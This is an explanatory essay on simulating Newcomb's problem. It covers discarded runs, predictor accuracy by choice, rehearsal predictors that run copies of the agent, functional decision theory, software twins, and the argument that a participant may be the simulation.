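The profit from randomising comes entirely from runs in the bottom left cell, which the program discards. Changing the guess rate cannot restore that profit, because no counted run pays more than $1,000,000. A policy that gains $250 against one kind of predictor therefore appears to lose $249,750 in the simulation.

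To simulate the likelier-act predictor, a program should keep a run only if the forecast matches the act the agent is likelier to take, whatever the agent then does. For this agent it would keep the 5,000 runs in the left-hand column, which average $1,000,250. The programmer has to know p or estimate it from earlier runs.

Filtering on the actual choice can hide larger gains than this. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* also covers Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death predicts whether the agent will flee to Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent survives only by going to the other city. If the agent can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, EDT recommends tossing it, since the agent might then escape. But in a simulation that kept only the runs in which Death predicted correctly, the agent would die every time, with or without the coin.

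### Whether a deterministic agent can choose

The discarding method is therefore most reliable with deterministic agents, but some people deny that such an agent has anything to decide. On this view, which Aaronson calls the "Wittgenstein" position, a predictor who is always right would leave the agent no freedom to choose, so the problem makes no sense. In a vote at Aaronson's lecture, nine students chose one box, one chose both and nine called the question meaningless, though many voted twice. Aaronson agreed both that the question was meaningless and that one should take one box.

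Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, discussed the problem as a game between a seer and a player. According to Neal, Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what the player should do if the player's earlier character determines the choice. He softened this claim for choices that are not rigidly determined, but then the seer cannot be perfectly accurate. Using a deterministic agent makes the counted runs equivalent to games with a perfect predictor, but if Mackie is right, there is no point in advising that agent.

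The general form of this worry is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which Aaronson sets out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago determines what people choose today. Nobody can alter that state, so nobody can alter today's choices, and nobody has free will. Compatibilists, who think free choice is compatible with determinism, deny that these conclusions follow.

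Neal takes a compatibilist view. His conditions for Newcomb's problem require participants to be free to reconsider and perhaps reach a different conclusion, but he uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which need not imply indeterminism. He credits the decision theorist James Joyce with a fuller account of how such freedom fits the problem.

Two simple programs illustrate the compatibilist reply. One calculates the expected payoff of each act and takes the better one. The other takes one box whatever the payoffs. Both are deterministic, and both take one box in the standard game if the first calculates as EDT does. But if the transparent box held $2,000,000, the first would take both boxes and the second would still take one. A compatibilist can say that the first program chooses, at least in a minimal sense, because its output depends on a comparison of the options. This seems a better test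 of choice than whether the output could have differed with everything else the same. The test cannot be applied using the discarding method, however, because the two programs have identical counted runs.

Aaronson discusses programs that must make bets while knowing that exact copies of them exist. He considers the reply that a program does whatever its code determines, but calls it a "worthless tautology" because it is true of every program and gives no guidance to any.

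Randomising an agent's choices does not obviously make it freer. Aaronson accepts the common point that merely probabilistic unpredictability, like that of a radioactive atom, has nothing to do with what most people mean by freedom. He also notes that the Consequence Argument works just as well if the past fixes only the probabilities of today's choices. An agent that chooses by two coin flips is harder to predict than one that always takes one box, but it has no more control over the flips than over its code.

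The counted runs also don't show that the agent lacked a choice. Aaronson suggests in his lecture that he would be convinced he had no free will if, after he had chosen, he were shown a card on which somebody had correctly predicted his choice. A discarding program can produce thousands of such cards for any kind of agent, even one whose choices are undetermined. The cards are not evidence that anybody foresaw the choices, because the program also printed wrong cards and threw them away. So the "Wittgenstein" objection, whatever its force against a real predictor, does not apply to coin flips with the wrong guesses discarded.

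According to a more recent argument, a deterministic agent makes no decision once the predictor has examined it, and the real decision comes earlier. Suppose the player has to submit a program, and a competent reader inspects the code and fills the boxes before the program runs. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box, because the code causes the million to be in the box. On this view, the dispute arises only because people treat running the program as a second decision. A commenter on Aaronson's 2005 post had made a similar suggestion, and Aaronson agreed with it. The commenter proposed that free will consists in choosing which circuit to run, and that one then hands the circuit to the predictor and is bound by the choice.

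Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) make a related argument in *The philosopher's paradox*, which treats the final choice as the result of a process that began before the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. A defender of the earlier-decision argument could answer that a perfect predictor would have foreseen the reconsideration. Another objection is that the argument changes the question. Two-boxers already agree that it pays to be a one-boxer before the prediction. They disagree with one-boxers about what to do afterwards, and someone who never had the chance to pick a program still has to choose between one box and both.

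The argument helps even less when the simulation relies on discarding runs, because its predictor never reads the player's code. A coin flip decides whether the box is filled, and the program the player submits doesn't affect the flip. A player paid for every run should therefore submit the two-boxer, while a player paid the average of the counted runs should submit the one-boxer.

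## Whether every run is a run of the same agent

The last step of the discarding method compares one-boxing runs with two-boxing runs, and it is not obvious that both can be runs of the same agent. In Newcomb's problem, one agent chooses between two acts, but someone picking a program to submit is choosing between two agents.

### What two runs can have in common

A decision process is the procedure an agent uses to get from what it knows to a choice, and two runs share one if the same procedure produces the choice in both. For example, a deterministic program, E, could read the payoff table and a figure for the predictor's accuracy, then take the act that EDT recommends. E would take one box in every run where it reads an accuracy of 0.99, and both boxes in any run where it reads 0.5, because 0.5 is below the 0.5005 threshold for one-boxing. The decision process is the same in all these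 runs, but the input differs, so the agent has different beliefs about the game.

Agents that are merely similar have less in common than this. Two people who learned decision theory from the same teacher might agree about nineteen problems out of twenty but disagree about Newcomb's problem. Each one's choice is some evidence of what the other will do, but doesn't guarantee it.

Two runs can share a decision process without being alike in every detail, just as programs in different languages can carry out the same steps. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a whole person, with everything they have learned and seen, from their decision algorithm, a much smaller part that exists in many more places. Aaronson uses behaviour as the test, and counts anything that is enough to predict your future behaviour as another copy of you. The two tests can disagree if behaviour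 is checked in too few situations. A program that always takes one box would predict E perfectly as long as E reads 0.99, but would fail if the figure dropped to 0.5.

*Simulating Problems* raises the concern of which details a simulation can leave out, and compares it to testing a bazooka on a cheap model tank with no tracks or crew. The model blows up, but the tracks might have protected a real tank. For programs, reading the code can often settle the question. If E never reads the run number, runs that differ only in that number give E the same input. Nobody can inspect a person's reasoning this way, so the claim that two people share a decision process is always partly a guess.

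### The dilemma

Let C be a program that follows CDT and therefore takes both boxes whatever accuracy it reads. With a fair coin as the predictor and 0.99 as the input, 10,000 runs of each program give roughly these results:

| | Counted one-boxing runs | Counted two-boxing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program E | 5,000, averaging $1,000,000 | none |
| Program C | none | 5,000, averaging $1,000 |

If every run uses E with the same input, there is no two-boxing average to compare with the $1,000,000. If the programmer runs both E and C, both averages exist, but the $999,000 difference is between the winnings of two different agents. E has to choose between two acts of its own, and none of the runs show what E would get by taking both boxes after reading 0.99.

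Varying the input fills the gap in the table but doesn't solve the problem. If E reads 0.99 in half the runs and 0.5 in the others, the same program produces both averages. But this compares an agent who thinks the predictor is excellent with one who thinks it is guessing, and an agent who has read 0.99 cannot choose to have read 0.5.

A randomising agent avoids the dilemma, since the same process with the same input sometimes takes one box and sometimes both. But its one-boxing and two-boxing runs differ only in how its coin landed. It also loses the main advantage of determinism, which is that a deterministic agent's counted runs are the same as games with a perfect predictor, whatever the guess rate.

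Experiments on people face this dilemma too. Neal requires the population in Newcomb's problem to include people who take one box and people who take both. He points out that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, which would make prediction trivial. He concludes that much of the predictor's skill must be in working out which method of deciding each person will use. Since each person plays only once under Neal's conditions, comparing one-boxers' takings with two-boxers' means comparing different people. Bamberger's complaint to Gardner, that one-boxers compare two groups rather than one person's alternatives, therefore applies to experiments on people as well as to simulations.

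### Comparing two programs

Choosing the two agents carefully can partly fix this problem. In a mixed population, one-boxers and two-boxers may differ in education, age or anything else. A programmer can instead copy E and add a final line to the copy that reverses its choice. The original then takes one box and the copy takes both. Since they are otherwise identical, no other trait can explain a difference in their payoffs.

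The copy is still a different agent from E. It works out that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, but its extra line makes it take both boxes anyway. Its results therefore don't show what would happen if E weighed the options and reached a different conclusion.

Researchers usually compare different subjects by pairing them under the same conditions, but discarding runs also rules out this method. Suppose the programmer uses each of 10,000 coin tosses twice, once for E and once for its reversed copy. Before any runs are discarded, the copy earns $1,000 more than E in every pair. But the two programs always choose differently, so each toss matches only one of them, and the discard removes one run from every pair, however similar the programs are otherwise.

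### Overall accuracy and accuracy for each choice

When the agents differ, a predictor can score highly without any skill. Neal reports that Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978; first published in 1975), took high accuracy to mean a high score over all participants.

Take 10,000 agents of whom 100 take one box, and a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing. It is right 9,900 times, or 99% of the time. But it is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer:

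| | Agents | Correct forecasts | Counted runs | Average, counted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 100 | 0% | 0 | none |
| Two-boxers | 9,900 | 100% | 9,900 | $1,000 |
| Everybody | 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 | $1,000 |

No counted run contains a one-boxer, so the program cannot compare the acts. A fair coin, though right only half the time, would leave about 50 one-boxing runs and 4,950 two-boxing runs, which is enough to calculate both averages and keeps the population's proportions. Accuracy among the counted runs is 100% with either predictor, so it doesn't show this difference. A programmer should therefore also report the accuracy for each choice before discarding any runs.

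*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) describes how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory separates the two figures. Jeffrey added a second table to the usual table of outcomes. It lists the probability of each state given each act. The predictor's accuracy belongs in this second table, with a separate entry for each act. For the predictor that always forecasts two-boxing, the probability of a correct forecast is 0 given one-boxing and 1 given two-boxing. These sum to 1, which is less than 1.001, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

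In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor also makes the same forecast for everybody, but the participants don't know which forecast it is. They learn only that some proportion R of people make the more common choice, and that the predictor forecasts that choice. Suppose R is 0.99 and a participant thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely to be the common choice. She can picture two groups of 10,000 people, one with 9,900 one-boxers and a full box for everybody, the other with 100 one-boxers and an empty box for everybody. Of the 10,000 one-boxers in the two groups, 9,900 find the million. If she regards herself as typical, taking one box should make her 99% sure that the million is there.

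So a participant can face a conflict between EDT and CDT even when the predictor can't tell people apart. As in the example with 100 one-boxers, the predictor's accuracy is 100% for one choice and 0% for the other, but she doesn't know which choice it gets right until her own choice gives her some evidence. Her beliefs about the forecast should therefore depend on what she knows as well as on the predictor's record.

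### What a participant knows about herself

Neal therefore states the accuracy requirement twice. One version is the requirement of equal accuracy for both choices, as an outside observer would measure it from past results. The other version concerns the participant while she deliberates. Nothing she knows should rationally change her probability that the forecast is right, given either choice:

P(right | one-boxing and B) = P(right | two-boxing and B) = R

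B stands for everything she knows that could matter, such as living in Paris, having a headache, or having just remembered Nozick's argument for taking both boxes. It also includes any inclination she already feels and whatever she knows about the predictor's method. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, similarly requires that no evidence relevantly distinguish the person choosing from everyone else who ever faces the problem.

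High accuracy makes the condition easier to believe. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, a participant can suspect that she belongs to the other 10% because of some unusual trait. She would find it harder to believe that she belongs to the other 0.01% if the predictor were right about 99.99%.

Neal's two groups of randomisers, who take one box with probability 0.8 and 0.2, show how the observer's condition can hold while the participant's fails. The predictor recognises the groups and forecasts each group's likelier choice. With 5,000 people in each, the expected results are:

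| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Average, one-boxing | Average, two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 group | 4,000, all forecast correctly | 1,000, all forecast wrongly | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 0.2 group | 1,000, all forecast wrongly | 4,000, all forecast correctly | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both groups | 80% forecast correctly | 80% forecast correctly | $800,000 | $201,000 |

The bottom row satisfies the observer's condition with R = 0.8, and one-boxers there average $599,000 more than two-boxers, but within each group two-boxers average $1,000 more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A participant in the 0.8 group can deduce her forecast, so the 80% in the bottom row doesn't apply to either of her acts.

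Before her coin lands, the probability that the forecast will be right is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for randomisers, which requires only that this overall probability equal R. But the weaker condition has the same limitation as the overall score in Levi's reading, because EDT requires the probability that the forecast will be right given each act.

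### A predictor that uses categories of people

Neal argues that a predictor could satisfy both conditions without fantastic technology. It would sort people into categories by background or simple measurements, and find out how often people in each category take one box. In his example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. Out of 10,000 people, the larger category contains 400 one-boxers and 7,600 two-boxers, and the smaller one contains 1,100 one-boxers and 900 two-boxers.

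The obvious rule is to forecast each category's more common choice. The predictor then correctly predicts 1,100 of the 1,500 one-boxers (73.3%) and 7,600 of the 8,500 two-boxers (89.4%), so its accuracy depends on which choice the person makes. It can make the two figures equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category, as before, and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

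A programmer could also replace the coin with this predictor and discard its mistakes, which would keep about 7,700 runs instead of 5,000. Because the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, one-boxers would make up 15% of the runs kept, the same share as in the population. The obvious rule would keep 8,700 runs, but the one-boxers' share would fall to 12.6%. Discarding mistakes preserves the mix of agents only when accuracy is the same for both choices, as it is with a fair coin.

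To collect the statistics, Neal's predictor would have to deceive a sample of people into believing that they are already playing against a predictor of known accuracy, because people may not do in a real game what they say they would do in an imaginary one. It would then check whether their choices make that accuracy achievable and, if not, start again with a new sample and a lower claimed accuracy. Neal thinks this would eventually succeed, because people in different categories differ in almost everything else they do.

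A little experimental evidence suggests that choices in Newcomb's problem are predictable in this way. Neal discusses an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They falsely told 40 people that a program had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice. Of these, 65% took one box. The researchers later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices. The rule would need to be tested on new people to find out how accurate it is.

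Whether the participant's condition holds depends mostly on what she knows about the categories. Neal criticises a story in *The philosopher's paradox* in which an oracle, Cassandra, asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she knew that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she could have worked out the forecast before choosing. If a participant knows her category and knows that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it with probability f, the probability of a correct forecast is f if she takes one box and 1 − f if she takes both. These sum to 1, as they would if the predictor tossed a coin, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

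The condition holds if she doesn't know her category, even if she knows every other detail of the method. Her choice is then evidence of which category she is in, and so of the forecast. It can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea how its members choose, because her own choice is then evidence about theirs. Neal calculates the probabilities for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7 and two categories. He assumes that before the participant learns this accuracy, she considers every rate of one-boxing in each category equally likely. If the categories are the same size, she should give the forecast a 0.7 chance of being right whichever act she chooses. If they contain 80% and 20% of people, the chance is about 0.72 for someone in the larger category and 0.63 for someone in the smaller one. It is lower in the smaller category because a predictor can do badly with a small group and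 still reach its overall accuracy.

Private knowledge, which Neal considers the greatest threat to the condition, has a similar effect. Suppose the predictor uses two equal categories, and the participant knows she has a trait that only 20% of people share and that the predictor knows nothing about. Under similar assumptions, her probability that the forecast is right falls to 0.56, compared with about 0.73 for people without the trait. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret or by making them narrow, since a trait that seems unusual may be common within a narrow category.

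These failures don't necessarily change EDT's recommendation. A probability of 0.56 for both acts breaks Neal's condition, but it is above 0.5005, so EDT still recommends taking one box. In the most lopsided case in Neal's calculations, a participant in the smaller category should give the forecast a 0.769 chance of being right if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. These sum to 1.056, which is above the 1.001 threshold for EDT to recommend one box. She can't use the published accuracy as it stands, but her choice is still evidence about the forecast.

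### Applying other agents' results to oneself

An agent can apply frequencies from other agents' runs to its own case if they are given separately for each choice, come from a complete record, and would not be changed by anything the agent knows about itself or the predictor. Runs of the same deterministic program on the same input fully meet this standard, but they cover only the choice that the program makes. Other people's runs cover both choices, but it is hard to show that a particular person resembles the people who made them. Even if she does, the frequencies should not decide her choice according to causal decision theory (CDT), and Neal himself recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that uses categories.

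*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a forum post, uses a record of this kind. Its predictor, Omega, has been right in all 100 observed games, all played by other people. If the record is complete, luck is not a serious explanation, since coin tosses would match 100 choices about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But if Omega tosses a coin and hides its mistakes, it needs only about 200 games to collect 100 successes. One reply in *Simulating Problems* concluded that an agent who believes Omega is doing this has no reason to take one box. It argued that a real correlation between forecast and choice requires a causal connection somewhere, such as a common cause.

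The counted runs are a record of this second sort, although they pass a test that is difficult for Neal's predictor. If they are divided by age, education, headaches or any private trait, every forecast in every group is right, because the program has removed all the others. A participant who knew that her run would count could therefore be certain that the forecast was right, whatever else she knew about herself. But the program decides whether to count her run only after she has chosen. While she deliberates, a fair coin's forecast is as likely to be wrong as right, whichever act she chooses. Nothing she knows about herself can change these odds, because the coin has no connection with her.

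## Forecasts made by running a copy of the agent

A programmer can forecast a deterministic agent's choice by running the agent instead of flipping a coin. The programmer runs it once as a rehearsal, fills the opaque box according to what it does, and then runs it again for the money. If both runs have the same input, the agent makes the same choice in both, so every forecast is right and the program discards no runs.

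When the forecast comes from a rehearsal with a copy of the agent, the box is already full or empty before the paid run begins, and nothing in the paid run can change it. This differs from filling the box to match the agent's choice after it is made, where the choice that collects the money also controls what is in the box.

The rehearsal is reliable only if the agent is deterministic and its input does not reveal which run it is in. If every rehearsal began with the word "test", an agent could take one box when it read that word and both boxes otherwise, and it would collect $1,001,000 every time. Discarding runs requires much the same conditions, so whenever a programmer can show that discarding is faithful to Newcomb's problem, a rehearsal alone would have been enough.

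A rehearsal also needs fewer runs for each counted game. With a fair coin, 10,000 runs of the agent yield about 5,000 counted games. With a rehearsal, the same 10,000 runs yield 9,999, because the agent never changes its choice and one rehearsal can serve for every later game. Discarding still has one practical advantage, because it needs only one run from each agent. A person who has rehearsed the game remembers it, so their input is different the next time, whereas 10,000 strangers could each play once against a coin. But nobody could then check that those strangers would have chosen the same way again.

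This method also loses accuracy when the agent randomises. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the rehearsal fills the box with probability p, as under Aaronson's rule. At p = 0.75, the forecast is right only 62.5% of the time. If the agent is pseudorandom, the programmer can restore perfect accuracy by starting both runs from the same seed.

An agent that could run the forecasting program on itself could still defy its forecast. Aaronson points out that a predictor can avoid this problem if it has slightly more computing power than the agent. A program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, but an agent limited to n² steps would run out of time before it finished simulating the predictor.

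Neal accepts that if the participant were an artificial intelligence running on a digital computer, a predictor could forecast its choice perfectly by running a copy of it. He sets the case aside because the standard problem is about what people should do. He also thinks it unclear whether running such a participant twice would produce two conscious beings or one.

### Replacing the agent

Rehearsing and discarding give the same record for any one deterministic agent, but they give different results when the programmer replaces the agent. Take the programs E, which takes one box, and C, which takes both. Over 10,000 paid runs, with a fair coin for the discarding method, the results are roughly these:

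| Source of forecast | Agent | Full boxes | Counted runs | Average, counted runs | Average, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | E | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rehearsal | C | 0 | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Coin | E | 5,000 | 5,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Coin | C | 5,000 | 5,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

If the program makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, replacing E with C leaves the opaque box empty in every game and lowers the payoff by $999,000 a game. If it flips a coin instead, the replacement doesn't change what is in the box, because the coin lands the same way for either agent. The program then counts the half of the runs it would have discarded with E, and the average payoff over all runs, including the discarded ones, rises by $1,000.

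With rehearsals, the programmer can also replace the agent in only one of the two runs:

| | E rehearses | C rehearses |
|---|---|---|
| E plays for money | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| C plays for money | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is the payoff table of Newcomb's problem, and the dispute is about which cells to compare. A follower of CDT changes only the paid run, because the rehearsal is over, and finds that C earns $1,000 more in either column. Someone who thinks the two runs must change together compares the top left and bottom right cells, and finds that E earns $999,000 more.

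### Dependence on a shared decision process

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend treating the agent's choice and the prediction as changing together. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision process everywhere that process runs. An accurate predictor has a model of that process, which is in effect a copy of the agent.

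Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so anyone who reads one answer can be fairly sure of the other, although neither calculator affects the other. The link need not be causal, since calculators invented independently by humans and aliens would also agree. But it is more than a correlation such as matching colours. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. A rehearsal and a paid run agree because they compute the same function, whereas a coin and a choice that happen to match are only correlated, like the calculators' colours.

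This distinction separates FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. EDT, in its usual form, recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision process. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a test that a follower of CDT should accept. If she could commit in advance, she would commit to taking one box, since that would affect the prediction, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

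Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it requires reasoning from impossible premises, which nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do. On a given input, E takes one box as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, E must imagine its own code giving an output that it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

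The agent can't solve this problem by imagining that it runs a different program, as the programmer did by replacing E with C. The predictor has modelled E, so the agent would have to imagine an accurate model of E behaving like C, which raises the same difficulty. The programmer avoids it by having access to both runs, which an agent in the middle of the paid run lacks.

Defenders of CDT say that a game can reward any way of choosing, however foolish. For example, a predictor could pay people who always pick the option whose name comes first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it foresees. The rehearsal program also responds only to the act, since it fills the box for any agent that takes one box, whatever the agent's reasons. But this reply doesn't settle whether the agent has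 a good reason to take one box once the rehearsal is over.

### Software twins

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce functional decision theory with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons as she does but chooses in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

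Identical software in identical circumstances would reason alike, even if human twins might not. Suppose somebody copies a deterministic program, puts the copies in simulated rooms with identical contents, and places the computers so far apart that no signal can pass between them before both have chosen. Both copies would write the same thing on their whiteboards, even if they were offered ten million dollars to write different things. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would either both cooperate or both defect.

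Under CDT, each copy should nevertheless defect, because neither affects the other and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. If a copy starts out 99% sure that the other will defect, its expected payoff under CDT is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But a copy that cooperates will certainly get $1,000,000, so $10,000 is a strange figure to use. A defender of CDT can answer that the figure serves only to compare two acts with the other room held fixed, not to forecast the copy's winnings. Yet holding the other room fixed means imagining a difference between the copies that their code rules out. This seems a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's problem, since there is no predictor who could be rewarding irrationality.

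The argument is much weaker for people who merely resemble each other. Neal describes two embezzlers who face the same payoffs and thinks both should defect. If embezzlers are paired at random from a population in which 60% cooperate, cooperators average $600,000 and defectors $601,000, so cooperators gain nothing from the resemblance.

### Whether a reliable predictor must contain a copy

People are much harder to copy than software, so the case of the twins applies to a human participant only if predicting her requires something like a copy. Aaronson argues that it does, because she could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. To account for every such method, a predictor would need to know everything she knows. Aaronson therefore calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science whose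 solution would solve every other problem in their class.

This shows what a predictor would need to predict anybody reliably, however they made their choice. Some agents, such as E, can be far easier to predict, and a predictor needs only a few facts about each person to be moderately accurate. For an accuracy such as 0.9999, though, Neal agrees with Aaronson. Some people's choices would depend on whether a certain memory surfaced or their pencil broke mid-calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain.

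Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether a mind can be copied the way a program can. Quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original, so a simulation could at best reproduce the coarser features of a brain. Neal suspects that this would be enough to create a conscious being much like the participant, but that for some people the simulation would often choose differently from the original.

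### The argument that the agent may be the copy

A rehearsal has to look to the agent exactly like the paid run. An agent who knows that the predictor uses rehearsals therefore cannot tell, while deliberating, whether it is in a rehearsal. From this, Aaronson and Neal independently concluded that even somebody who rejects evidential decision theory (EDT) should take one box. Aaronson dates the idea to about 2002. Neal says in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he wrote a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

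Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is the worse act if she is the simulation. CDT can recommend taking one box even if she thinks she is probably not the simulation. If c is her probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one box when c × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − c) × 1,000, which means when c is greater than 1/1,001.

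Neal's 2026 analysis also works out what EDT recommends if the simulated and real participants make the same choice with probability R:

One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

The last term is the same in both lines. When the two participants choose differently, the real one is equally likely to be the two-boxer, who gets $1,001,000, or the one-boxer, who gets nothing. The lines differ by R × $999,000, so EDT now favours one box at any accuracy above zero, whereas before it required an accuracy above 0.5005.

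When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT measures the effect of one participant's choice, but there are two participants, so the gain if both take one box is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. At R = 0.5, where neither choice is evidence of the other, EDT and CDT give the same figure.

The argument makes the same recommendation as FDT, but for a different reason. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a participant who may be a simulation influences either the forecast or the real choice, but never both. FDT treats a single output as determining both.

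Nozick asked what a friend who could see into both boxes would advise, and the answer is always to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not exist if the participant is a simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking only one box.

This argument assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to have the money. If she does not, her choice matters to her only if she is real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But decision theorists usually take an agent's preferences as given, and a program that values only the money paid to its own run seems coherent. The argument also doesn't make CDT recommend cooperation between software twins. Each twin plays for its own money, so a twin that is unsure which one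 it is still gains $1,000 by defecting.

### A majority of three simulations

Simulations may be unreliable, so Neal considers a predictor that runs three of them and forecasts whatever the majority do. He looks only at variation that comes from deliberate randomising, since three deterministic simulations would always agree. Suppose the real participant and all three simulated ones take one box with probability p. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is

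m = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the expected payoff is

m × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Setting the derivative to zero gives 6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000. The payoff is highest at p = 0.999833, where it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the payoff from always taking one box.

Randomising pays because a single simulated two-boxer cannot change the majority. At this value of p, the real participant takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games, which adds an average of 16.7 cents a game. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes in the same game, which happens about once in 12 million games and costs an average of 8.3 cents a game.

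A participant who follows CDT can arrive at the same p while deliberating. She is one of four, so she has a 1/4 chance of being real. If she is one of the simulations, her choice changes the forecast only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

At p = 0.999833, the participant is indifferent between taking one box and taking both. She would prefer both if p were slightly higher and one if it were slightly lower, so the policy is stable. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make a single choice.

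The same formula gives taking one box an advantage of −$250 at p = 0, because a lone simulated one-boxer cannot change a majority of two-boxers. Participants who expect one another to take both boxes therefore have no reason under CDT to take only one, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. CDT is compatible with the best policy here but does not guarantee it. This outcome cannot occur with only one simulation, since taking one box is then better by $499,500 whatever the other participant does.

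### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues apply the argument to a less accurate predictor that first tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability one half and ignores the agent. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An agent who takes one box finds the million with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, so the expected payoff is $750,000. An agent who takes both boxes finds it with probability 0.25 and has an expected payoff of $251,000.

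The agent's probability of being the simulation is now controversial, because heads produces only the real agent, while tails produces a real one and a simulated one. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. In it, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfing" keeps the probability of heads at one half, because the agent would face the boxes either way, and splits the other half between the two agents produced by tails. "Thirding" gives each of the three possible positions a probability of one third.

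| | Real, after heads | Real, after tails | Simulated | CDT's advantage for one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

CDT recommends taking one box on both the thirder and halfer views, but its recommendations can differ when the small prize is larger. With $400,000 in the transparent box, one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT calculates the advantage of one-boxing as 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, and takes one box. A halfer calculates it as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, or −$50,000, and takes both, averaging $100,000 less than the thirder.

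This agrees with a result that Cooper and colleagues take from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. If the agent is a thirder and the predictor depends on the agent only through exact copies, CDT always permits the policy with the best average payoff. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many predictors that don't run copies, but only where a small change in the agent's choice rate makes a small change in the forecast. That excludes a predictor that forecasts whichever act is more likely, because its forecast jumps when the choice rate passes one half.

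### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

A participant in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor has already decided whether to fill the box. Someone who may be a simulation does not know this, and her own choice may determine whether the box is filled. A two-boxer can therefore accept every calculation above and still recommend taking both boxes in the original problem, where the choice cannot affect what is in the box.

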